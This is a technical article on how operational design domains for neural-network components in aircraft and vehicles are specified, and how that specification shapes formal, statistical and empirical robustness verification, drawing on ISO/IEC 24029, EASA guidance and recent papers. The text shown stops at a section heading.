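# Operational design domains and the choice of robustness verification methods for learned systems

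## Operating conditions, robustness and three families of methods

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system, or a learned component inside it, to work. For a driverless shuttle, the conditions might be one fixed route, dry roads and speeds below 30 km/h. For a camera-based landing aid, they might be daylight, a paved runway and a minimum visibility. The system may well still work outside its ODD, but nobody has committed to showing that it does.

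The concept matters most for components that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, especially neural networks. An inspector cannot tell from a trained network's weights how it will behave in haze, so someone has to produce evidence, which can be a mathematical proof, a failure rate with a confidence level, or a record of tests. How precisely the ODD specifies the conditions largely determines which of these an engineer can get for a given requirement.

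### From road vehicles to aircraft

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road-vehicle automation, where the usual reference is J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes an ODD for automated driving as including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". For example, a motorway feature may require a central barrier and no pedestrians.

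*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending ODDs beyond vehicles to AI systems in general, arguing that most algorithmic assessments audit general properties of a system and ignore where people will use it. It compares this approach to type certification in aviation, where an authority approves one particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

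The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE definition and split it into two levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, a guidance document that precedes formal rules. The operational domain (OD) states the conditions in which the whole system should function, in line with the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how. The ODD applies to the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the trained model together with the conventional hardware and software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Aircraft makers have long had to identify operating and environmental conditions, but EASA added the second level because it considers those descriptions too coarse for the people who collect training data and design the model.

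A runway detector for daylight approaches, a neural network that finds the edges of the runway in images from a forward camera, might have an OD of daylight, paved runways and visibility of 3 km or more. A data engineer would have little idea from this which images to collect, so the ODD has to add quantities that matter only because there is a camera. EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can also be narrower than the OD. If the detector performs well enough only when visibility is above 5 km, its ODD starts at 5 km, and between 3 and 5 km the rest of the system has to work without the detector. In exceptional cases, EASA allows a range to be wider in the ODD than in the OD if this improves the model's performance. The applicant traces each ODD parameter back to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one.

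System-level ODD boundaries do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to the model, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), whose application is vision-based landing. For example, a landing approach into a low sun is clearly a daylight approach, but the image may be almost white.

### Robustness and its four properties

Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance when conditions vary, but definitions differ on how much variation this covers. The technical report TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) uses the phrase "under any circumstances", while EASA uses "under all foreseeable conditions". No evidence could establish robustness under every possible circumstance, whereas foreseeable conditions can at least be written down.

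TR 24029-1 is Part 1 of a series on the robustness of neural networks, and most of the vocabulary in this field comes from that series. Part 1, published in March 2021, gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full International Standard on the use of formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods and is a draft dated 8 December 2025. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development at stage 40.60, the close of voting, and the Serbian standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. Neither lists a published edition, so the wording of Part 3 may still change.

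In Part 2 ISO/IEC sets out four properties that an engineer can check, and adds that the list is not exhaustive.

Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. An engineer can pose it as a closed question (does the output vary by less than this threshold?) or as an open one (what is the largest region over which the output is stable?). EASA gives the closed version for a model $f$ as a formula:

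$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

A system is stable if its outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever two inputs differ by less than $\delta$. For the runway detector, a little sensor noise should not move the reported runway edge by more than a pixel or two. Stability is not enough for robustness, because a detector that mistakes the taxiway for the runway in every version of an image is still stable. The property also makes sense only where the correct behaviour is itself regular, and ISO/IEC advises against using it on chaotic systems.

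Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It looks like stability with the sign flipped, and the distinction lies in the kind of change. Noise should leave the output alone; an informative change should not. If the aircraft drifts ten metres to the left, the reported runway position ought to shift. (The note to this definition in the 2023 standard has a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when the change is informative. The 2022 draft had it the other way round, and the published note is probably a slip.)

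Relevance is the ranking of inputs by their effect on the output. For example, pixels along the runway edge should outrank pixels on a nearby motorway. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC is wary of relevance as a statistical measure because each analysis is valid for only one input, a person has to judge whether the ranking is acceptable, and generalising from such judgements amplifies that person's bias.

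Reachability concerns whether an agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. When an autopilot steers by the detector's output, each output affects the next image, and a small error can compound. An engineer may then need to know whether the aircraft can be, for example, thirty metres off the centreline just before touchdown. The inputs form a sequence in time rather than a set of independent images, and sampling can miss the sequences that lead to such a deviation. ISO/IEC therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only where the output space is small enough to cover properly.

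### Local and global robustness

Any of these properties needs a statement of which inputs it covers. A local robustness property holds around one given input. The example in Part 2 from ISO/IEC is an image that the network correctly classifies as a car: the property is that every image produced by rotating the original within 5 degrees also comes out as a car. If $x_0$ is the image and $R_\theta$ a rotation by angle $\theta$, the claim is

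$$f(R_\theta x_0) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for all } |\theta| \le 5^\circ$$

The rotated images make up the perturbation set, which is the set of changed images on which the engineer checks the network. Local properties are more common because they are easier to specify. Someone only has to pick an image from the test set and say which changes to it are allowed. However, the guarantee covers only that image and its perturbation set, so a proof about one photograph of a car doesn't guarantee anything about another photograph.

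A global robustness property holds over all possible inputs in the domain. ISO/IEC's example is air traffic collision avoidance, where each input is a physical quantity, such as the distance to the other aircraft or its closing speed. An engineer can justify a minimum and maximum value for each quantity, and these ranges together define the inputs over which the property has to hold.

Images cannot be handled this way, because a single pixel has no particular meaning. The set of all 8-bit colour images with $n$ pixels is finite, with at most $256^{3n}$ members, so ISO/IEC counts it as a bounded domain. But for one million pixels that number has about 7.2 million digits, and almost every image in the set is random noise. A global property over the whole set would mostly concern pictures that no camera will ever take. The makers of the runway detector want a property over all images of runways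 on daylight approaches, but nobody can write that set down as ranges of pixel values.

### The question behind each family

In Part 1, ISO/IEC sorts methods for assessing robustness into three families, which are easiest to tell apart by the question an engineer asks.

Engineers use formal methods to check whether a property, such as staying within safety bounds, holds for every input in a set. They model the network as a mathematical function, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and run an analysis that ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

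Statistical methods assess how often a property fails. ISO/IEC's example is the number of defective units a factory process produces. Part 1 defines this family broadly enough to include any performance metric with a threshold on a chosen dataset. For safety arguments, the useful part of the family is inference from sampled inputs to a failure rate, with a stated confidence level. A score of 99% on a test set is not enough on its own, because somebody still has to argue that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see.

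With an empirical method the question is what happened in the cases tried, and whether it was satisfactory. Field trials and benchmarks belong here.

The border between statistical and empirical methods is a little artificial, since both rest on observation. ISO/IEC separates them by reproducibility. Anyone who repeats a statistical measurement on a specified dataset gets the same result, while an empirical assessment may include a test pilot's opinion. ISO/IEC concludes that evaluators usually need both. It also concedes that no family of methods currently measures robustness as a whole, and that each supplies partial indicators that an evaluator has to combine.

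### Why every family needs the domain

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard describes robustness as "inseparable from the domain where a neural network is operating". The draft of Part 3 extends this point to all three families of methods, stating that any evaluation requires a description of the domain of use and of the perturbations the system is likely to meet. The required form of that description differs between the families.

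A proof needs a bounded set of inputs, so it cannot cover an attribute (one described property of the operating conditions, such as visibility) that has no limits in the specification. "Rotated by at most 5 degrees" defines such a set, but "daylight" can define one only after somebody replaces it with numbers and works out how the conditions they describe change the pixels.

Estimating a failure rate requires a distribution of operating conditions, because the rate is an average over them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the runway detector fails on 1 image in 10,000 in clear air and on 1 in 100 in haze. If 5% of approaches are hazy, it fails on about 6 images in 10,000 overall. In a region where 40% are hazy, it fails on about 41, although neither the network nor any limit in the ODD has changed. The draft of Part 3 gives a similar example, in which developers build a speech recogniser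 for equal numbers of men and women and then use it where 80% of the speakers are men. ISO/IEC treats that shift in proportions as a robustness concern in its own right. EASA's definition of an ODD also accounts for such shifts, because it includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range.

A test needs a list of conditions to try. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* concedes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, so test cases must cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Without an ODD, testers cannot tell which scenarios are essential or when the list is long enough.

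All three families of methods are also limited by what the ODD leaves out. EASA uses "novelty" for data that lies inside every stated range but would fall outside the ODD if one more parameter were included. If the specification for the runway detector omits the state of the surface, a snow-covered runway on a bright day with 20 km visibility is formally inside the ODD. A proof over the stated ranges, an estimate from snowless images and a complete pass through the test list could each be valid for the ODD as specified but irrelevant to that landing.

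The demand for a precise operational domain falls hardest on learned components, which are the least able to meet it. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* states that in most cases a learned model is used because the operational domain cannot be specified well. If anyone could define in numbers what a runway looks like from the air, for example, a conventional program might be enough to recognize one.

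This problem affects some families more than others. A formal analysis cannot start until somebody has specified the set of inputs and the expected response. Statistical assessment is less demanding. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC accepts that a dataset can capture a condition implicitly, so a team can collect hazy images without defining haze. The difficulty then lies in choosing the images. ISO/IEC admits in Part 1 that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and that this often depends on human judgement.

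## What a specification of operating conditions contains

A specification of operating conditions can name the relevant attributes, put bounds on each, state how they depend on one another, and give a probability distribution over them. Each step adds precision and makes it possible to check something new. The table shows the runway detector's ODD written in all four ways, using only two attributes and invented figures.

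| What the specification states | ODD of the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Named attributes | Visibility $V$; distance to the runway $D$ |
| Bounds | $5 \le V \le 50$ km; $0.5 \le D \le 8$ km |
| Dependencies | The same bounds, and $D \le V$ |
| Distribution | The same region, with $V$ below 8 km in 20% of images, from 8 to 20 km in 30% and above 20 km in 50%; $D$ spread evenly within each band |

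If a specification only names its parameters, a reviewer can check that every training image has a value for visibility and distance, and can ask what is missing, such as the height of the sun. But the names are not enough to decide whether a given approach is inside the ODD.

Bounds on each attribute determine which conditions are inside the domain. An engineer can then sort recorded approaches into inside and outside, a tester can find the extremes, and a runtime monitor can compare the measured visibility with the 5 km bound. The bounds also give a formal analysis a finite region to work on, although somebody still has to supply the input map, which relates these conditions to the pixels. But the region is a rectangle, and one of its corners combines a distance of 8 km from the runway with 5 km visibility, so the runway isn't visible in the image. An analysis of the whole rectangle would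 correctly report a failure there, but the result would be uninformative.

The dependency $D \le V$ excludes the corner of the rectangle where $D > V$. This corner is only 1.3% of the rectangle's area, but if it is included, the claim that the detector finds the runway everywhere in its ODD is false. Rules like this can also contradict each other, so an engineer has a reason to check with an automatic solver that at least one combination of conditions satisfies all of them.

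A straight-line rule like this one produces a flat-sided region, or polytope. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that a convex polytope cannot represent nonlinear dependencies. One example is a car's minimum turning radius, which grows faster than its speed. Some road-safety researchers instead divide the ODD into many small pieces, called micro-ODDs, each with its own bounds.

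A distribution is what an engineer needs for a failure rate, and for checking representativeness. In the example, images with visibility below 8 km occupy about 5% of the permitted area but make up 20% of the images in use. A test set spread evenly over the region would contain roughly a quarter of the haze that the camera is going to meet. (One way to write such probabilities down is to attach them to an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations.)

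Each step also adds a statement that can be wrong. The rule $D \le V$ is nearly true by definition, but the 20% has to come from weather records and holds only for the airports in those records.

### Road-vehicle taxonomies

Road-vehicle engineers have done the most work on naming attributes, which they organise in a taxonomy, a hierarchy that runs from broad groups down to single measurable properties. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, which informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). ISO 34503 sets requirements for the hierarchy and for the format in which developers use it to define an ODD. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503. It adds examples, explains the grammar more fully, and omits the content that the ISO standard superseded.

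The taxonomy has three top-level groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as junctions, lanes and the road surface. Environmental conditions cover weather and airborne particles, and also connectivity, because a vehicle may rely on a satellite or radio link. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

A developer then writes statements over these attributes. In the tabular format of ISO 34503, each row has a qualifier, "include" or "exclude", next to an attribute and its values. Conventions differ on how to treat an attribute that has no row. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive ODDs, which contain only what the developer lists, from permissive ones, which contain everything the developer does not exclude. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based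 Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 34503 for another convention, in which developers assume that an unlisted attribute doesn't affect the system, and somebody must then validate that assumption.

If no row of the table mentions snow, a snow-covered road is outside a restrictive ODD and inside a permissive one. Under the convention that Werner and colleagues follow, snow is assumed not to affect the system until validation shows that it does. Two companies with identical tables could therefore disagree about whether the vehicle may drive on snow.

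### Machine-readable specifications

When a standard is written in natural language, each company has to build its own software format. ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 to provide a common format. OpenODD defines a technology-independent data model and shows how to write it in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in a spreadsheet. The model also covers the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, so software can compare them with the permitted conditions.

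ASAM's concept paper required every attribute to be "measurable and verifiable", which rules out many ordinary terms, such as "bad weather". ASAM also intends OpenODD to support statistics on exposure, or how often vehicles encounter an attribute. With these statistics, a specification would describe a distribution over operating conditions.

Skoglund and colleagues took a language that already existed. Pkl is a configuration language that Apple developed and used to manage variants of its phones. Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a set of Pkl templates, which a developer fills in to create a particular ODD. These lines, abridged from their example, concern a lane:

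```
const speed_limit_global = 30.0

lane_dimension : Float(isBetween(2.7, 3.2)) = 2.7
direction_of_travel : Direction_of_travel
speed_limit : Float(isBetween(0, speed_limit_global))
```

The lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the developer must choose left-hand or right-hand traffic before Pkl can produce an ODD. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31, the Pkl evaluator stopped with an error that showed the violated constraint and the line containing it.

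This check of the document prevents an engineer from writing an ODD that breaks the template, but it doesn't test whether 30 was a sensible limit or whether the vehicle will stay within it. The number 30 also has no unit in the code, so the evaluator would treat 30 km/h and 30 mph as the same value.

The example also shows how easily a dependency between conditions can become a fixed bound. Skoglund and colleagues explain that lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if trucks are present, but the published lines require every lane to be at least 2.7 m wide, with or without trucks. Pkl supports conditional rules, so this is a simplification in the example, not a limit of the language.

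Skoglund and colleagues judged that their own work fulfilled five of eight criteria and partly fulfilled the other three. The main weakness is traceability. Pkl has no built-in version management, and the code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so a person has to make sure that each parameter keeps its meaning in translation.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) mathematically models the OD for automated vehicles and its relation to the ODD. According to Christensen and colleagues, that model, though mathematical, still cannot handle constraints on combinations of parameters. They add that most ODDs today are in practice a space of parameters with ranges, like the names and bounds in the runway example.

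### Data categories for aeronautical products

For road vehicles, engineers mostly work from scenarios, such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway, and use the ODD to decide which ones to test. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data. It identifies the parameters that describe the inputs a learned component will receive, then classifies each input by the kind of data point it is. According to the paper, road guidance is unsuitable for direct use in aviation because the regulation differs, the assurance requirements are stricter, and any new method has to fit established practice for aircraft systems.

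Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters into three dimensions. Environmental parameters describe what lies outside the aircraft, such as temperature and wind, or brightness and blur for an optical sensor. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and pitch angle. System health parameters specify whether the component has to keep working when, for example, a sensor has failed or a control surface is damaged. Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution. Kaakai and colleagues note that the real ODD is often a subset of the region that the ranges span, which allows for dependencies between parameters.

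The worked example is a learned component used during takeoff, whose operating conditions are described by altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The component's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The ODD of the trained model inside the component starts at 0 ft because there is too little takeoff data from airports below sea level. The categories below refer to the model's ODD.

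| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their extremes | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved inside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
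| Novelty | Data inside every stated range that one more parameter would exclude | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data |

(Kaakai and colleagues first define a corner case as having at least one parameter at its extreme, which would include every edge case. Their example requires two or more, as the table does.)

Some corners don't occur in practice. Mach 0 at 15,000 ft is within both ranges, but it describes an aircraft standing on a runway at that altitude, and no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and count it as an outlier. The speed range may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the component is not intended for them or the specification is missing a requirement.

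The category of a data point depends on which ODD is used to classify it. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but an interior point for the component around it, because the component's ODD continues down to −1,300 ft. Inputs from below sea level are therefore within the component's ODD but outside the model's, so the component's conventional software has to recognise them and keep them from reaching the model.

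Each category calls for a different defence. The system can detect outliers and switch to another function. For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sensors, since a scaling error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Novelty is harder to handle because a monitor could recognise the unusual temperature only if temperature were already one of the parameters, in which case the data would be outliers. Occasionally the model's output is so far out of range that a monitor catches the effect. Otherwise the only defence is to identify the right parameters during design, so a mistake in the list of parameters can undo careful work on their bounds.

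Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet formally shown that their categories cover a whole ODD. Their scheme is still likely to be influential, because it comes from the joint working group of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE that is writing a process standard for learned components in aviation (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected the standard to be published that year.

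### From the concept of operations to the learned component

EASA does not prescribe how an applicant should derive the ODD of a learned component from the OD of the whole system. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a five-step procedure. The developers write the concept of operations, specify the OD, and break the system down into functions to identify which the learned component performs. They then derive the component's ODD and finally choose the model's inputs and architecture.

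The derivation begins with the developers deciding whether each attribute in the OD matters to the component's function. If it does, they classify it either as a physical range or as an influence on the distribution of the data, such as the flight rules that other aircraft follow. Werner and colleagues admit that this classification is partly subjective. Next, the developers translate the attributes into quantities that the component perceives, add the characteristics of the sensors, and check standards and existing datasets for attributes they have missed. Experts then review the result.

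Werner and colleagues tried this on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system written in Python. It uses neural networks to compress advisory tables that are too large for onboard computers. The VCAS network advises pilots to climb or descend, and the HCAS network advises them to turn left or right.

The OD of PYCASX covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft. Absolute altitude means little to VCAS, which needs only the height difference between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft per minute, and the ODD looks at most 60 seconds ahead, so the largest difference that the two aircraft could close is

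$$\Delta h_{\max} = (5{,}000 + 5{,}000)\ \text{ft/min} \times 1\ \text{min} = 10{,}000\ \text{ft}.$$

The ODD of VCAS therefore has a relative altitude between −10,000 and 10,000 ft where the OD had two absolute altitudes.

The finished table lists 16 attributes, with a column for the distribution of each. The column reads "constant" for the seven attributes with a single permitted value and is blank for the other nine. Werner and colleagues explain that the missing distributions depend on data that nobody has collected yet. This is reasonable at this stage, but the ODD is not yet enough to estimate a failure rate.

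The constants include a pilot reaction time of 0 seconds and a GPS error of zero, both simplifying assumptions. If the reaction time is taken literally, this ODD excludes any encounter involving a human pilot.

The format cannot express dependencies between conditions. If the permitted speeds depend on the flight rules, the table can only give the range that covers every case. Werner and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the format's inability to describe conditions that change over time. One row of the OD table also excludes "any" adverse weather without giving values, so a single specification can mix numerical ranges with conditions that are only named.

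Werner and colleagues compare their result with an ODD that MLEAP, a research consortium, wrote for the same kind of system. The MLEAP version has six attributes and gives no units. It doesn't mention the type of aircraft, so it implicitly allows helicopters. The objection about units is justified, because Werner and colleagues themselves describe the MLEAP speeds, which go up to 1,200, as feet per minute, which would limit the aircraft to about 12 knots. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per second, which gives about 711 knots.

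Werner and colleagues validated the PYCASX documents by checking them against 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives. They judged eight completely fulfilled and three partly fulfilled, including the one on the set of parameters for the ODD. They were assessing their own work on one system, and existing standards already describe that system's operating conditions well. The result shows that developers can follow the procedure, but it gives little evidence about whether a second team would arrive at the same ODD.

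### Operating conditions from recorded data

Werner and colleagues advise developers to use existing datasets only to discover further attributes, not to generate an ODD, because the data may not represent all the conditions of use. Christensen and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the DLR framework, do generate an ODD from data in a paper first posted in January 2026. They argue that experts can often state the range of a parameter but find it nearly impossible to write down how the parameters interact, especially when weather is involved. They present the method as a support for expert knowledge.

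The procedure begins with recorded states of the system, each a list of numbers such as relative altitude, climb rate and time to closest approach. The developers set some states aside for calibration and remove near-duplicates from the rest. Around each remaining state $x_i$, called an anchor, they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine all $N$ functions into a single affinity $\alpha$:

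$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of each bell. The bells are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow around isolated ones, so a stray recording doesn't bring a large region into the ODD. A condition $x$ is inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$.

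The developers use the calibration states, which they set aside at the start, to set the threshold $\zeta$. They choose an acceptable rate of wrongful exclusion, say 10%, and set $\zeta$ so that a future state's affinity falls below it with at most that probability. The guarantee assumes future states come from the same source as the calibration states. If some recorded states are known to be outside the ODD, an algorithm narrows the nearby bells until the affinity at each of those states is below a chosen limit.

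The result can be curved or have holes, so it can express dependencies that the DLR table cannot. To demonstrate this, Christensen and colleagues excluded a region from the VCAS data in which the aircraft are within 300 ft vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, then tested points from that hole. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the anchors, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they gave it states from the hole as known exclusions.

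However, it does not provide a distribution. Duplicates must be removed because repeated recordings would distort the bells. As a result, a state visited a thousand times has the same effect on the region as a state visited once, and the counts are kept only as documentation.

An ODD drawn from data may have the same gaps as the data. Christensen and colleagues tested for this on the collision avoidance systems, whose intended ODDs are known from earlier research. They built a region from recorded states and compared it with the known ODD at a million sample points. In the table, precision is the share of accepted points that belong to the known ODD, and recall is the share of points in the known ODD that the method accepts.

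| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Precision at every threshold | Above 0.999 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest positive threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the threshold for 10% wrongful exclusion | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Even at the lowest threshold, the method misses more than a third of the sample points in each known ODD. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which don't cover large parts of the ODD. The recorded states come from within the known ODD, so a region that stays close to them will rarely extend outside it, which makes the high precision less impressive.

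The last row of the table is the most worrying. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of valid states, the method excluded 41% of the sample points in the known VCAS ODD and 54% of those in the known HCAS ODD. This does not violate the guarantee, because the 10% limit applies to states like the recorded ones. But the calibration states have the same gaps as the anchors, so calibration cannot reveal them. Only comparison with a known ODD revealed the gaps, and a team that needs this method will usually not have a known ODD.

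A gap of this kind is at least conservative, because a monitor would treat the unvisited conditions as outside the ODD. An attribute that never varied in the recordings is more dangerous. In the VCAS data, the other aircraft always flies level. Because a constant contributes nothing to the calculation, Christensen and colleagues dropped the other aircraft's climb rate from the parameters, so the resulting region has no coordinate for it. Unless somebody adds a separate check, an encounter with an aircraft climbing at 3,000 ft per minute can count as inside the ODD, even though the data contain no climbing aircraft. In the terms of Kaakai and colleagues, the gap is now a source of novelty. Comparing the region with the known ODD could not reveal the gap, because the known ODD omits the same parameter.

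The DLR framework's own ODD for VCAS does include climb rates for the other aircraft, up to 5,000 ft per minute in either direction. It is also wider than the known ODD in the data experiment, which covers 30% of its range in relative altitude, 60% in the climb rate of the system's own aircraft and 67% in time, or about 12% of the combined volume of these three ranges. Christensen and colleagues chose the smaller ranges deliberately, in line with earlier research, so the difference is not a failure of their method. It shows how much two ODDs for the same function can differ when one starts from the intended use and the other from the available data.

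Christensen and colleagues also caution that a dense cluster of recordings shows only that a system has operated in those conditions, which may not be safe. An unsafe condition in the data stays inside the ODD unless somebody labels it unsafe. The method is therefore most useful for comparison with an ODD written by experts. Where the two disagree, either the recordings are incomplete or the experts have allowed a combination that does not occur.

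### Domains that resist bounding

Free text is harder to bound than aircraft encounters, which involve physical quantities with natural limits. For example, a model might read defect reports written by pilots and assign each one to a maintenance category. An engineer could limit reports to 1,000 characters from a set of 100 symbols, but this still allows $10^{2000}$ texts of the full length, nearly all of them gibberish. The properties that affect the model's performance, such as whether a report is ambiguous or describes two faults at once, have no units or extreme values.

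*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* acknowledges that ODDs for general models will require a new taxonomy. One of its starting points is the application, because the same model may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. For the defect reports, developers could specify the language, aircraft type, writers and reporting form. This would give them a useful list of attributes with a few bounds, but it would not define a region that contains all sensible reports and nothing else.

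A claim such as "the model assigns every report in its ODD correctly" cannot then be proved, but an engineer can still prove a narrower, local property. For example, if ten words in one report each have four acceptable synonyms, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the report. This is few enough to run the model on every version. If the assigned category never changes, the result is a proof for that report and those synonyms.

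The developers can also estimate a failure rate if they define the domain by its source. Without having to define what a report is, they could draw a random sample from all the reports that one airline filed in a year, have mechanics check the categories, and estimate the error rate with a stated confidence level. The estimate would apply only to that airline and that year. Extending it to the next year's reports requires an argument that pilots will keep writing about similar faults in a similar way.

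Some guarantees do not depend on the text. For example, conventional software around the model can ensure that the output is always one of the twelve valid categories, or that a mechanic reads every report before the aircraft flies again. The developers can also change the task so that pilots choose the affected system and the symptom from short menus, which lets the engineer check every combination.

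## How operating conditions become a set of model inputs

ISO/IEC defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". This definition uses attributes of the world, such as visibility, to describe inputs that are arrays of numbers, but a proof applies only to the arrays.

Let $C$ be the set of conditions in the ODD and $g$ the input map, so that $g(c)$ is what the model receives in condition $c$. A verifier, the program that carries out a formal analysis, examines some set of inputs $X$. Its proof covers the ODD only if $X$ contains every input that the permitted conditions can produce:

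$$g(C) \subseteq X$$

A condition rarely determines the input completely. In the two-attribute ODD of the runway detector, any two approaches with 10 km visibility at 3 km from the runway count as the same condition, but one runway may be wet and the other streaked with tyre marks. Let $u$ stand for all the factors that change the input without appearing in the specification, and $U$ for the values they can take. The set $X$ then has to contain the inputs for every combination:

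$$\{\,g(c,u) : c \in C,\; u \in U\,\} \subseteq X$$

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models a sensor this way, with lighting and weather as the extra factors for a camera on a braking car. The factors in $U$ are hard to handle because people seldom set limits on factors they left out of the specification. Adding an attribute to the ODD moves a factor from $U$ to $C$, where it gets limits.

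If $X$ is too small, the proof does not cover some conditions inside the ODD, and the verifier's output does not show this. If $X$ is too large, a proof still covers the ODD but is harder to get, because the verifier may find a failure on an input that no sensor would produce. How closely an engineer can fit $X$ to the ODD depends on what is known about $g$.

| Inputs or changes | Input map | What a proof leaves open |
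|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude, closing speed | The identity, apart from rescaling | Whether the sensors report true values |
| Brightness, rotation, blur | A formula applied to an existing image | Other images, and factors missing from the formula |
| Fog, wet tarmac, an unfamiliar building | A simulator or learned generator | Whether the stand-in can produce everything the camera might see |

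### Inputs that are already attributes

The inputs of the collision avoidance network VCAS, such as relative altitude, are also attributes of its ODD, so the input map is the identity, $g(c) = c$, and the ranges in the specification can serve directly as $X$. According to Akinwande and colleagues, research on verifying neural controllers has concentrated on this case.

The identity assumes perfect sensors, as does the PYCASX specification, which sets GPS error to zero. If the measured height difference could be wrong by 50 ft, two aircraft 10,000 ft apart could produce an input of 10,050 ft, and $X$ would have to extend that far.

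Rescaling is a less obvious complication, because networks usually receive normalised numbers instead of feet. ACAS Xu, a family of collision avoidance networks that researchers use as a benchmark, has a property about a distant, slow intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 ft away and flies at no more than 60 ft/s, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. Verifiers normally receive this property in normalised values, where the limit of 1,500 becomes

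$$\frac{1500 - 7.5189}{373.9499} \approx 3.9911.$$

Few pilots would recognise the normalised value 3.9911 as a safety requirement, and an error in the conversion would produce a valid proof of the wrong property. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for this difference between the property an expert states and the one a tool checks. With CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, an engineer writes the property in physical units, together with the normalisation. CAISAR then builds the normalisation into a new, larger network and passes the result to existing verifiers.

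The specification in physical units was more readable but harder to verify. On ten ACAS Xu properties, the verifier PyRAT proved six in normalised form but only two in physical units, and ran out of time on the rest. Another tool, nnenum, gave the same answers in both forms for seven properties and crashed on the other three. A Python version of the verifier Marabou reported counterexamples to four properties that other tools had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect that rounding explains at least one of these, because CAISAR writes numbers in double precision and the networks compute in single precision.

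CAISAR can also express properties that involve several networks, such as two networks giving nearly the same output, but every verifier timed out on that example. For images, Alberti and colleagues say that fully specifying correct behaviour is often impractical, "if not impossible". CAISAR can attach an input map to a network, but somebody still has to write the map.

### Perturbation sets and changes with a formula

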